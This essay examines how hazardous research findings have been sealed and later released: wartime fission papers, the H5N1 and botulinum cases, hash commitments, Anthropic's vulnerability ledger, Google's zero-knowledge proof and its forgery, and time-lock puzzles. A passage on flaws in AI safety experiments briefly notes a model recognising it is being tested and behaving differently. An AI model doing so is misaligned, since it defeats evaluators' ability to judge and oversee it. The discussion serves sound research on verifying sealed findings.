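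The Society achieved the more urgent aim, secrecy during the war. Moore said the scientists had also wanted to be able to claim their discoveries. The papers came out about sixty years too late for that, when they were useful mainly to historians.

### The failed pact of 1939

Journals can act as custodians too, and physicists tried to use them that way before the war. The idea came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had worried about nuclear weapons since the early 1930s. Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs the attempt from the participants' letters and interviews.

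In March 1939 Szilard and Fermi, working in separate teams at Columbia University, found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which made a chain reaction conceivable. Szilard wanted to keep the result secret. Fermi thought secrecy went against scientific morality but agreed to go along with the majority, and the Columbia physicists asked *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Szilard's friends then cabled Joliot's group in Paris to propose a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt secured their priority, but the journals would wait to print them until it was certain that no harm would follow. In the meantime, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

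This was effectively a deposit with controlled access for trusted colleagues, and it had a release condition but no backstop date. Leading British physicists, a rival group in Washington and John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, agreed to support it. The French refused because they believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing research money if somebody else published first. They also expected copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A mistaken press release had persuaded them that the key facts were already leaking out in America.

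Joliot's group had already announced in *Nature* that the neutrons existed. On 22 April it published an estimate of how many each split releases, and that paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A British physicist decided to warn his government. Two separate letters from German scientists reached the authorities in Berlin, and Weart thinks the paper may also have helped start the Soviet programme. He judges that the pact came "within an inch of success". That seems generous, since such a pact needs every capable laboratory to join and one of the two best had refused. Columbia and Paris had made the same discovery within weeks of each other, so silence at Columbia alone would have gained very little time.

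### The papers that *Physical Review* held

The outbreak of war soon led French, British and German physicists to stop publishing on fission, but the United States was still neutral and its journals remained open. In February 1940 Szilard tried again with a paper of his own, which argued that a nuclear reactor could probably be made to work. In his covering letter, Szilard (1940), he told Tate that someone should first make inquiries in Washington because the subject bore on national defence, and Tate held the paper.

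Others followed, not always willingly. Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withdraw his doctoral thesis when it was already in proof. Louis Turner of Princeton wrote to ask whether he should hold back a speculative paper on uranium. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, falsely implying that an official secrecy effort was under way. The government's uranium committee had left secrecy to the physicists. Szilard saw that withholding papers was unfair to young scientists, who needed publications to build a reputation, and suggested paying them extra for not publishing.

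The withheld result that may have mattered most was Anderson and Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and could therefore be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to suppress it, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually told him to keep it quiet. Later in 1940 German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong and abandoned carbon for a much rarer material, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart suggests that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

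This is the best evidence in the six cases that withholding a result kept it from an adversary, but it is still a guess about what would have happened otherwise. A more careful German experiment would have found the right answer without help from Columbia. Mills notes that by 1942 the German programme had concluded that fission was unlikely to affect the outcome of the war and had moved its resources elsewhere, and a correct value for carbon might or might not have changed that judgement.

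### Breit's committee

Szilard's method depended on his hearing about each dangerous paper in time. On 15 June 1940 *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed a new element forming in uranium, the first step of the process that Turner's withheld paper predicted. McMillan and Abelson had not seen any connection with weapons. Because Turner's paper was secret, they did not know it existed and had no warning that their own work was sensitive. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

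By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had begun to organise a more systematic effort. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history of the bomb project, dates his proposal to a meeting of the National Research Council in April 1940. Weart, who interviewed Breit, dates it to around the beginning of June. Breit wrote to journal editors asking them to send him any paper on fission before they printed it. His committee circulated the manuscripts by post, cleared the harmless ones and held back the rest, which went only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish everything eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

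Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. It had no legal power, and government officials took no part in its decisions. The editors cooperated because France was collapsing as they read Breit's letters. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such scheme six months earlier.

The scheme was public. TIME reported on the "voluntary censorship" of American science and noted that *Physical Review* had so little non-secret research to print that it now appeared once a month instead of twice. The committee could keep the details from foreign governments, but they could still draw conclusions from the lack of published research. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, a Soviet physicist, recalling years later that America's failure to respond to a Soviet discovery about uranium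 helped convince Moscow that the Americans were building a bomb. The recollection is late and the quotation second-hand, but the inference is an easy one to make.

Releasing the papers was simpler. On 5 March 1946 Tate forwarded them for publication and warned the president of the American Physical Society that they might attract "publicity and possible criticism in certain quarters", according to APS News (2024). The journal printed them that year. Turner's paper appeared with its original date of receipt in May 1940, as did a letter on the discovery of plutonium that Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley had submitted in January 1941. The authors kept their priority despite a delay that lasted about as long as the war that justified it.

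### The bird flu papers of 2011

In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The natural virus rarely passes between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

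In December 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that could be misused, recommended that both journals print the conclusions without the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding. The board also wanted public health officials and flu researchers to be able to get the missing details if they had a good reason to see them. The editor of *Science* said his response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a plan for giving them access.

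No such plan materialised. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified, check who they were, and stop them passing the details on. American freedom of information law and export controls on sensitive technology made this harder. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that no workable system could be ready soon, and preferred to publish the full papers after a delay. (IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, has since set up managed access for some sensitive biological data.)

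The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. This was about half a year after the board's first recommendation, and nobody had agreed at the outset on what had to happen before publication.

People still dispute whether the restriction was ever necessary. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, so the central idea was public before the board gave its advice. In February 2012 he explained that ferrets that caught his altered virus through the air had not died of it, which made the virus seem less deadly than early press reports had suggested. Most of the board came to think the revised papers would give little immediate help to someone planning harm and could help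 scientists watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, but six members still disagreed about Fouchier's paper. No known attack has used the published methods, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, since such attacks are very rare.

The delay gave flu researchers time to agree on a pause in such experiments. The pause began in January 2012 and lasted a year. The delay was too short for anyone to build a defence against the altered viruses, and nobody had made such a defence a condition of release.

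### The botulinum sequence

The next biological case had a much clearer condition for release. In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported that bacteria from a sick infant produced what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. The available antitoxins did not neutralise it properly in their tests, so someone with its genetic sequence might in principle have made a poison with no treatment. After consulting several government agencies, the researchers published their findings without the sequence. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* accepted this on the understanding that the sequence would follow once an effective treatment existed.

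The release condition here was tied directly to the reason for secrecy and gave researchers a definite goal. But the authors kept the sequence themselves and set no date for releasing it if the condition was never met.

The alarm turned out to be largely mistaken. Scientists published the bacterium's genome in late 2014, which showed that the toxin was a hybrid of type A and another known type. In 2015 Susan Maslanka and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that type A antitoxins, which hospitals already had, neutralised the hybrid completely.

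Barash and Arnon acted reasonably on what they knew. Publishing the sequence would have been hard to undo if they had been right, and their being wrong delayed other scientists by a little over a year. But withholding the sequence probably also made the mistake harder to correct. Any specialist who compared the sequence with the known toxins would have noticed the resemblance to type A and had a good reason to test the type A antitoxin again. Sealing an AI finding could cause a similar problem. If a laboratory wrongly concludes that a flaw has no fix, the people most likely to find one may not be allowed to see the flaw.

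### What the successes had in common

Breit's committee had the best results in keeping a hazard from spreading, but its circumstances were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the work. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office, so one cooperative editor could stop most of them. Physicists in the other leading countries had already largely stopped publishing because of the war. Szilard had tried much the same thing a year earlier, in 1939, and failed because one capable team would not join. AI research today looks more like 1939, because many competing laboratories in several countries work on similar problems and researchers can post a paper online without asking any editor.

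Breit also let selected colleagues read what he withheld, so the work could continue and someone could catch mistakes. The American bird flu board wanted to give selected readers similar access but had no body to provide it, and its restriction lasted only a few months. Too few people read the botulinum sequence to test the claim that justified keeping it secret.

Someone had to push for a deposit to be opened. Kowarski pressed the Academy, Bru pursued Doeblin's notebook for most of a decade, and Tate sent the fission papers to be printed. Nobody pushed for the Royal Society's envelopes, which stayed shut until a cataloguer found them. A release condition helped most when people could tell whether it had been met, as with the antitoxin. "Until conditions allow" was too vague to oblige anyone to act. A backstop date would have solved that problem, but none of the three wartime arrangements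 for hazardous papers had one, and neither did the two biological ones.

Six cases are too few to support firm rules, and the sample is biased. Historians know about deposits that somebody eventually opened or wrote about. An envelope burned in a war or taken back by an embarrassed author would leave little trace, and a spy who copied a sealed paper would have had good reason to keep quiet. Cases involving famous scientists or frightening subjects also attract far more attention than dull ones.

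The French Academy's archive is less distorted, because its commission opens the old envelopes whether or not anyone has asked about them, though it still lacks the ones that authors withdrew. The commission mostly finds work that was wrong, out of date or soon rediscovered by someone else. Few of those authors were hiding anything dangerous, so the archive cannot show how often a hazardous secret is worth keeping. But it suggests that scientists often overestimate how much their sealed results will matter.

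## How can outsiders check a sealed result before it is opened?

While a deposit stays sealed, outsiders can confirm that the depositor has not changed the document since a certain date. In narrower cases, they can also confirm that a file they cannot see passes a test that a computer can run. In 2026, Anthropic and Google each offered evidence of this kind for findings they were withholding. Neither announced an outside custodian, so both cases involve checking without escrow.

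### Hash commitments

A depositor who wants to fix the content of a document now and reveal it later can do so in four steps:

1. Attach a long random number, say 256 bits, to the document.
2. Compute the hash of the two together and publish it.
3. Keep the document and the number, unchanged to the last byte.
4. On the day of release, publish both. Readers compute the hash for themselves and compare.

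Cryptographers want a hash commitment to a sealed document to be *hiding*, meaning nobody can learn the document's contents from the hash, and *binding*, meaning the depositor cannot later produce a different document with the same hash.

The random number keeps anyone from working out the sealed document by guessing. Without it, if the document said only "the model passed" or "the model failed", anyone could hash both sentences and see which one matched. The same attack works on any document that a computer can guess in full, such as a form with a few blanks to fill in. With the random number attached, a guesser must also find the right number among 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. The depositor must keep the number secret until release and must not lose it, because nobody can open the commitment without it.

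The depositor writes the document and could prepare two versions in advance, so binding depends on *collision resistance*, the difficulty of finding any two files with the same hash. This is a stronger requirement than *preimage resistance*, the difficulty of finding a file that matches a given hash. For an ideal hash of n bits, finding a collision takes about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts, compared with about 2ⁿ for a preimage, because each new file can match any of the earlier ones.

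In 2007, the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger showed that a published hash can hide a document without binding anyone to it. They used an old hash function called MD5 to publish a hash of what they said was their prediction of the next year's US presidential election winner. They had prepared twelve documents naming different winners, all with the same hash, and could have revealed whichever one suited them. The hash still kept the contents secret, because nobody could in practice work backwards from an MD5 hash.

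Even with a secure hash function, a depositor can cheat by publishing separate commitments to several conflicting results and opening only the one that turns out to be right. The defence is a single public list that keeps every commitment visible, opened or not.

### Proving the date

A hash on the depositor's own website carries whatever date the depositor types beside it. To claim priority, the depositor needs a trusted timestamp.

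*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, a 1991 paper by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, describes how to date a document without revealing its contents. The author sends a timestamping service only a hash of the document. The service could simply sign the hash together with the time, but a dishonest service could then backdate a certificate. Haber and Stornetta therefore proposed linking the certificates in a chain, so that each includes a hash of what came before. To insert a false date, the service would have to redo every later certificate, including those its customers already hold. Later, a company the two founded printed a summary hash in the classified pages of *The New York Times*, where no one could alter it afterwards.

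Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, a timestamping authority receives a hash and returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number. Checking a token takes seconds, but the reader has to trust the authority to keep accurate time and protect its signing key. A thief with the key could backdate tokens. A cautious depositor can get tokens from two or three unrelated authorities.

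Public ledgers such as the Bitcoin blockchain also link their records in a chain, and thousands of computers each keep a copy. Services such as OpenTimestamps combine many people's hashes into one and write it into a Bitcoin transaction. The timestamp is accurate only to within an hour or two, which is enough for a research paper.

All these methods show that a document existed by a certain time. They don't show who wrote it, and someone could timestamp a stolen paper. The depositor should put the authors' names inside the document before hashing it.

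### Anthropic's fifteen hashes

Anthropic used hash commitments when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (7 April 2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote that they could not describe over 99% of the flaws the model had found because software makers had not yet patched them. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. To hold themselves accountable, they published fifteen hashes, seven of written reports and eight of working demonstrations.

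Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within "90 plus 45 days" of reporting the flaw to the affected party. They noted in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

Their explanation of the cryptography contains a slip. They say they rely on preimage resistance, and that for similar reasons they could not later reveal a different document with the same hash, but that second guarantee depends on collision resistance. The slip makes no practical difference because they used SHA-3-224, which has a 224-bit output. Finding a collision would take about 2¹¹² attempts, far more than any computer can manage.

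In mid-July the post still showed all fifteen only as hashes, including one for a flaw that had become public the morning the post was published. Anthropic could still have been within its promised time limit, which for a flaw reported on 7 April ended on 20 August at the latest, and it may have reported some of the flaws later. There seems to be no public record of Anthropic opening any of the fifteen since. Outsiders cannot tell whether any is overdue, because the time limit started when Anthropic contacted each software maker, and it did not publish those dates.

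### The ledger

Anthropic has since moved to a much larger system. When it launched its public dashboard of software flaws on 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects. An Oracle engineer copied those figures to a security mailing list the next day, so outsiders have a dated record that Anthropic does not control.

By 2 November, Anthropic had listed 7,349 hash commitments in the ledger. It had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. The ledger includes findings that Anthropic has yet to report, which presumably explain the gap of about 2,260 between commitments and reports, along with withdrawn and duplicate entries.

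Each entry at first shows only the hash and a date. Once Anthropic has notified the software's maintainers, the entry also shows the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and the type of flaw and links to the committed document, which anyone can download and hash.

Anthropic does not give a total for the findings it has revealed, so the nearest available measure is the official vulnerability records that go with them. On 2 November the dashboard listed 95 of the 230 records issued in the CVE system, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, and about 60 of 503 GitHub advisories. These figures don't give an exact count, because some revealed findings have no such record and some have two, but they suggest that most of the commitments are still closed.

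Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that each hash is computed from a document with about a dozen fields, including the project, the location of the flaw, a description, steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of any working demonstration. Anthropic fixes the order of the fields and removes stray spaces so that the same content always produces the same hash. The listed fields do not include a random number. This omission probably does no harm, since nobody is likely to guess several paragraphs of technical prose word for word. The format is unsuitable for a one-line result, which an outsider might guess and confirm by computing the hash.

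#### Whose dates?

The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic warns that they can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it, so they are not trusted timestamps. If the ledger dates a commitment to April, but the hash first appears in August and the software's maintainers fixed the same flaw themselves in June, outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it found the flaw first.

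Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has followed the ledger since its launch. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he found 18 revealed flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he noted that the ledger had received only two bulk updates and that its listed reveal dates did not match the days on which findings appeared.

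Anthropic publishes a hash of the whole record with every dated snapshot, so an outsider who saves a snapshot can detect any later change to it. Sending that hash to a timestamping authority at each update would give every entry an independent date at almost no cost.

#### Withdrawn entries

Anthropic says it never removes a hash from the ledger, which makes it harder to commit to many findings and quietly drop the bad ones. But it can mark an entry as withdrawn when it retracts a finding, when the flaw turns out to be already known, or when someone edits the details and so creates a new hash. If the withdrawal comes before the reveal, outsiders see only the old hash and its date, so they can't tell whether the finding was a false alarm or someone just corrected a typo.

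Garrity counted 2,736 entries after the second update. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of them, marked two as duplicates, and listed only 202 as fixed. He took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 91% of the findings outside firms had reviewed were real. The inference is weak, because an edited report counts as a withdrawal and patches take time. Anthropic could resolve this doubt by giving a reason for each withdrawal, which would rarely reveal anything dangerous. Its November update at least explained that some totals had fallen because it had found many duplicates among its reports.

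#### Missed deadlines

In June, less than three weeks after the launch, Garrity pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had already passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being revealed, and that another 168 would reach it within 30 days. He also thought the disclosure policy contradicted itself. In one sentence, Anthropic promised details after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first, but in another it said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two are compatible if "details" means a basic description and the "full technical details" come later, but the policy does not state this. The policy also allowed extensions, so a finding could pass 90 days without violating it.

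On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) confirmed that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still not public after the deadline in its current policy, but did not say how many. Anthropic gave the maintainers 30 more days and said it would publish the reports on the dashboard, starting on 1 January 2027.

In the same announcement, Anthropic shortened the deadlines for future reports. It explained that the old deadlines were based on the assumption that other people were unlikely to find the same flaw, but that it now sees this happening more often as models improve.

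| | Reported before 1 January 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| High- and critical-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Wait before taking an unanswered report to an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

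The older deadlines therefore apply to everything Anthropic has reported so far. Readers can easily miss this because Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* already lists the new deadlines and gives their effective date only at the end. The new policy still allows a 14-day extension when maintainers are making progress, and longer ones in extenuating circumstances.

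The new deadlines will not cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's free code-scanning service. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that the company did not say which deadline applies to these findings. The exception could be large. Of the 5,087 flaws reported by November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 directly to maintainers. An outside security firm had checked only the others, though Anthropic's own staff may have reviewed some of the 3,225.

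#### Commitment without escrow

Anthropic keeps the documents behind its hashes. If it lost them or decided not to publish them, the hashes would stay on the ledger, but outsiders could not recover the documents from them. Maintainers who have received a report could publish what they know, which gives the public some protection, but they may not have the exact file that Anthropic hashed. The public doesn't have this protection for findings that Anthropic has not yet reported to maintainers.

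Anthropic may well have had good reasons to miss its deadlines, since publishing a serious flaw before a patch exists can expose everyone who uses the software. But it made that decision alone and announced it afterwards. If a custodian had been instructed to publish on day 90, Anthropic would have had to ask for more time before then, and the custodian could have put the request on the record. A time lock would have opened the files at the deadline even if Anthropic had asked for a delay.

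The ledger is still useful. Garrity could count overdue findings only because Anthropic had published a list. Companies that seal AI safety research could publish a similar list, so that outsiders would at least know how much research was still sealed.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Unlike a hash, a zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden file has a particular property.

The usual introduction involves two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He then shows them again and asks Ann whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers Ben is convinced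 that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

Ben had to be present to make the swaps, which would not work for a proof that strangers check months later. Cryptographers solve this by deriving the challenges from a hash of the prover's own earlier messages. The prover cannot predict or easily steer the challenges, so she can write out the whole exchange and publish it.

Modern software called a zero-knowledge virtual machine extends the idea to ordinary computer programs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and prints the total. If the output is 5, the proof shows that someone ran the program on two numbers that gave 5, without revealing whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

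### Google's withheld circuits

Google used one to support a claim about code-breaking. Most cryptocurrencies depend on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. On 31 March 2026, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had designed two quantum circuits, or sequences of operations for a quantum computer, that would greatly reduce the computing resources needed for the attack. They estimated that it would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine, about a twentieth of earlier estimates.

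Google withheld the circuits to avoid giving attackers instructions. But Babbush and Neven also worried about making the claim without evidence, because even an unsupported scare can damage confidence in a currency. They consulted the US government and published a zero-knowledge proof in place of the circuits.

To build the proof, Google wrote and published a program that simulates a circuit on an ordinary computer. The secret circuit was the program's hidden input. The program ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs and stopped with an error if any answer was wrong. It also counted the qubits, the total operations and the Toffoli gates, whose number largely determines how long an attack would take. Google ran the program inside SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine from Succinct Labs. The resulting proof showed that the program had finished without an error and that the counts were below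 the published limits.

Passing 9,024 random tests is strong evidence that a circuit usually works, but not proof that it always does. A circuit that gives wrong answers on a fraction p of inputs would pass every test with probability (1 − p)⁹⁰²⁴. That probability is about 4 in 10⁴⁰ if the circuit fails on one input in a hundred, about one in 8,000 if it fails on one in a thousand, and about 40% if it fails on one in ten thousand. Rare failures do not matter much here, because the attack can tolerate them.

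The proof also covered less than the announcement did. The hidden circuits perform only point addition, a single step that the full attack repeats. Google's estimates of the number of physical qubits and of a running time of a few minutes rest on further calculations and on assumptions about future hardware, which readers have to judge as they would in any other paper.

### The forged proof

Two weeks later the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof with better figures than Google's on every measure, and Google's own checking software accepted it. The firm had found mistakes in Google's program, and said it had not discovered a better quantum circuit.

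| Limit in the proof | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

One mistake in Google's program affected its count of Toffoli gates. To save time, the program did not check that each operation in the hidden circuit had a valid code. Trail of Bits used invalid codes to make the program carry out Toffoli gates without counting them. The forged circuit actually used almost six million Toffoli gates.

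The other mistake let the firm ignore the rules of quantum computing. Operations of this kind on a quantum computer must be reversible, so a circuit cannot simply erase a qubit and reuse it. Google's program did not check that an operation's output was a different qubit from its two inputs, and when all three were the same qubit, the operation reset it to zero. The firm could then build what was essentially an ordinary computer circuit and pass it off as a quantum one. Its first working version still needed 1,288 qubits, and the firm had to use some clever arithmetic to get below Google's 1,175.

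Google responded quickly and patched its code, and Trail of Bits says the scientific claims are unaffected. But for two weeks, a reader with only the original proof and checking software could not have told a real advance from a fake one. The cryptography correctly showed that a particular program had accepted a hidden input, but that program was flawed.

A depositor who relies on such a proof should publish the checking program and give outsiders time to attack it before anyone acts on the result. The firm that found the flaws in Google's simulator says it could do so only because Google had published the program with thorough instructions.

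Trail of Bits also argues that a zero-knowledge proof cannot replace eventual disclosure, so a depositor who publishes one still needs a release date. The proof can convince people that they need to fix something, but defenders often need the technical details to do so, and other researchers cannot build on a method they have not seen.

### What only a human reviewer can check

Google's claim was unusually well suited to a zero-knowledge proof because mathematicians agree on the right answer to a point addition and a program can count gates. Few findings in AI safety can be checked by a program against an agreed right answer.

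The hypothetical research group described earlier found that a pre-release test could pass a model that should fail. A hash would fix the content of its write-up, and a timestamp would date it. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model gave particular answers and that a scoring program marked them as a pass. But the finding depends on the claim that the model should have failed, which is a judgement about what the model could do in the world and how much danger is acceptable. Nobody knows how to write a program that settles that judgement.

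Even the part of a sealed result that a computer can check takes a lot of computation. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given response. Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. A laboratory might accept that overhead for a few crucial answers in a sealed test. Outsiders would then know that it had not swapped in a safer model, which is a concern when a company tests its own products, but they still wouldn't know whether the test questions were good.

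These tools cannot detect several common flaws in AI safety experiments. The researchers may have tried forty versions of a test and reported only the one that gave a striking result. An automated judge may have misread the answers. The model may have recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently, or the team may have concluded that it had no abilities after making too little effort to elicit them. A false or careless paper can be hashed as well as a careful one, and a program that reruns a badly designed experiment will reproduce its result.

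Until the deposit opens, checking the paper requires a reviewer who has agreed to keep it confidential. Anthropic's ledger gives some idea of how much such a review can do. By November, outside security firms had examined 6,376 of the flaws its models reported, confirmed 94% as real, and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 88% of cases. But Garrity calculated that, among findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers by late summer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that serious. He also cites Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, who received five reports from Mythos and found that only one described a real vulnerability.

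The firms and the maintainers rated different sets of findings, so the figures are not directly comparable, and five reports is a very small sample. Still, software flaws are relatively easy to judge, because a reviewer can often run the demonstration and watch the program crash. If experts disagree about how serious a crash is, they will probably disagree more about whether an experiment shows that a model is deceptive. A sealed AI safety finding should therefore have at least one reviewer who knows the system it concerns and one with no stake in the outcome.

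The cryptography can make such a review more credible. The depositor gives the reviewers the whole package, including the random number. The reviewers compute the hash and check that it matches the one in the public notice. After reading the paper and rerunning what they can, they publish a short signed statement that quotes the hash and lists what they did and did not check. When the deposit opens, readers can use the hash to confirm that the reviewers saw the same document. The panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for NeurIPS could work this way with little extra effort.

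Every reviewer could leak the finding, so a depositor will want to keep the number small. But reviewers can also ask whether the finding needs to be sealed at all, and in the botulinum case, asking that might have exposed the mistake much sooner.

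## How can a document be made to unlock on a set date?

A reviewer who vouches for a sealed paper cannot make anyone publish it. Timothy May posted an early plan for guaranteeing release, *Timed-Release Crypto* (1993), to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography and privacy. He suggested copying the encrypted message widely and guarding only the key. The sender would split the key into pieces and pay independent escrow agents to hold one piece each until the agreed date. Any five of eight pieces might be enough to rebuild the key, so the plan could still work if a few agents went out of business. The agents could also wait for an event that everyone would recognise, such as a landing on Mars or the sender's death.

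May expected readers to object that his plan was no better than leaving an envelope with a lawyer. He replied that the agents would have little reason to peek because they would not know what they held, and that rating agencies could plant test messages to catch any who did. Two years later, May (1995) described the plan as "more conceptual than practical". It still needs people to act on the set date, and cryptographers have since tried to replace them with a long calculation or a network that publishes keys on a schedule.

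### Time-lock puzzles

*Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes an encrypted message whose key anyone can recover by computing for long enough. Each step of the calculation must depend on the one before, so that extra computers do not help. A key short enough for one computer to find by guessing for ten years would not meet this requirement, because a thousand computers could share out the guesses and finish in days, and a lucky guesser might find the key on the first day.

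They chose repeated squaring. The solver squares a number, divides by a fixed number n, keeps only the remainder and squares again. Mathematicians write "mod n" for the remainder after dividing by n. To make the puzzle, the creator does the following:

1. Pick two large secret primes, p and q, and multiply them to get n.
2. Choose t, the number of squarings the solver must do. If a computer manages S squarings a second and the lock should last T seconds, then t = T × S.
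3. Pick a starting number a, and compute b = a^(2ᵗ) mod n, which is the result of squaring a t times.
4. Add b to the key K that opens the file, to get C = K + b mod n.
5. Publish n, a, t and C, and destroy p and q.

The creator can avoid spending years on the third step because the powers of a, taken mod n, repeat after (p − 1)(q − 1) steps. She can replace the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), so the calculation takes a few thousand multiplications instead of trillions. The solver would need p and q to do the same, and nobody knows a practical way to recover them from a large enough n with an ordinary computer.

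With tiny numbers the whole puzzle fits on a page. Take p = 7 and q = 11, so that n = 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60. Start from 2 and ask for ten squarings. The solver gets

2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16.

For example, 16² = 256 leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 77. The creator instead computes 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and then computes 2⁴ = 16. The solver and the creator both get 16. If the key is 50, the creator publishes 50 + 16 = 66, and the solver subtracts 16 to recover the key.

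A solver could take a shortcut in this example by factoring 77 in their head or by noticing that the results repeat every four steps. Neither is feasible when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

### The 35-year puzzle that lasted 20

In April 1999, Rivest set a puzzle known as LCS35 to mark 35 years of computer science research at MIT. The solution would open a time capsule, and he wanted the puzzle to take about another 35 years to solve. Rivest explained in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* how he chose the number of squarings required. A computer of the time could do about 3,000 a second. He assumed that speeds would rise by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year after that, and settled on about 80 trillion squarings.

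Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the LCS35 puzzle on 15 April 2019 with an ordinary desktop processor. A team called Cryptophage finished on 10 May, using a new squaring method on a chip it had programmed for the task. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives Fabrot's computing time as three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* gives three and a half years. Dividing the puzzle's 80 trillion squarings by the computing times shows how much speeds had increased.

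| Solver | Squarings per second | Time for the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| A computer of 1999, never upgraded | 3,000 | More than 800 years |
| Fabrot | About 750,000 | 3¼ to 3½ years |
| Cryptophage | About 15 million | 2 months |

Nobody found a way to avoid the squarings, but Rivest said the resources needed for each one had fallen much further than he predicted. His estimate of how long the puzzle would last was off by less than a factor of two, which hardly matters for a time capsule. But a laboratory that had used the same puzzle to keep a hazardous finding closed until 2034 would have lost 15 years of protection. By 2019, a well-equipped team starting from scratch needed only two months to solve it.

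Puzzles can also open late, because somebody has to keep a computer working on them. Rivest and colleagues pointed out that a ten-year puzzle will stay closed for about fifteen years if nobody starts on it for the first five. Fabrot seems to have begun around the start of 2016, and Rivest did not know anyone was trying. This is another drawback for a deposit, because the first solver can read the finding without telling anyone, and the person most willing to run a computer for years to solve the puzzle may be the one who wants to misuse the finding.

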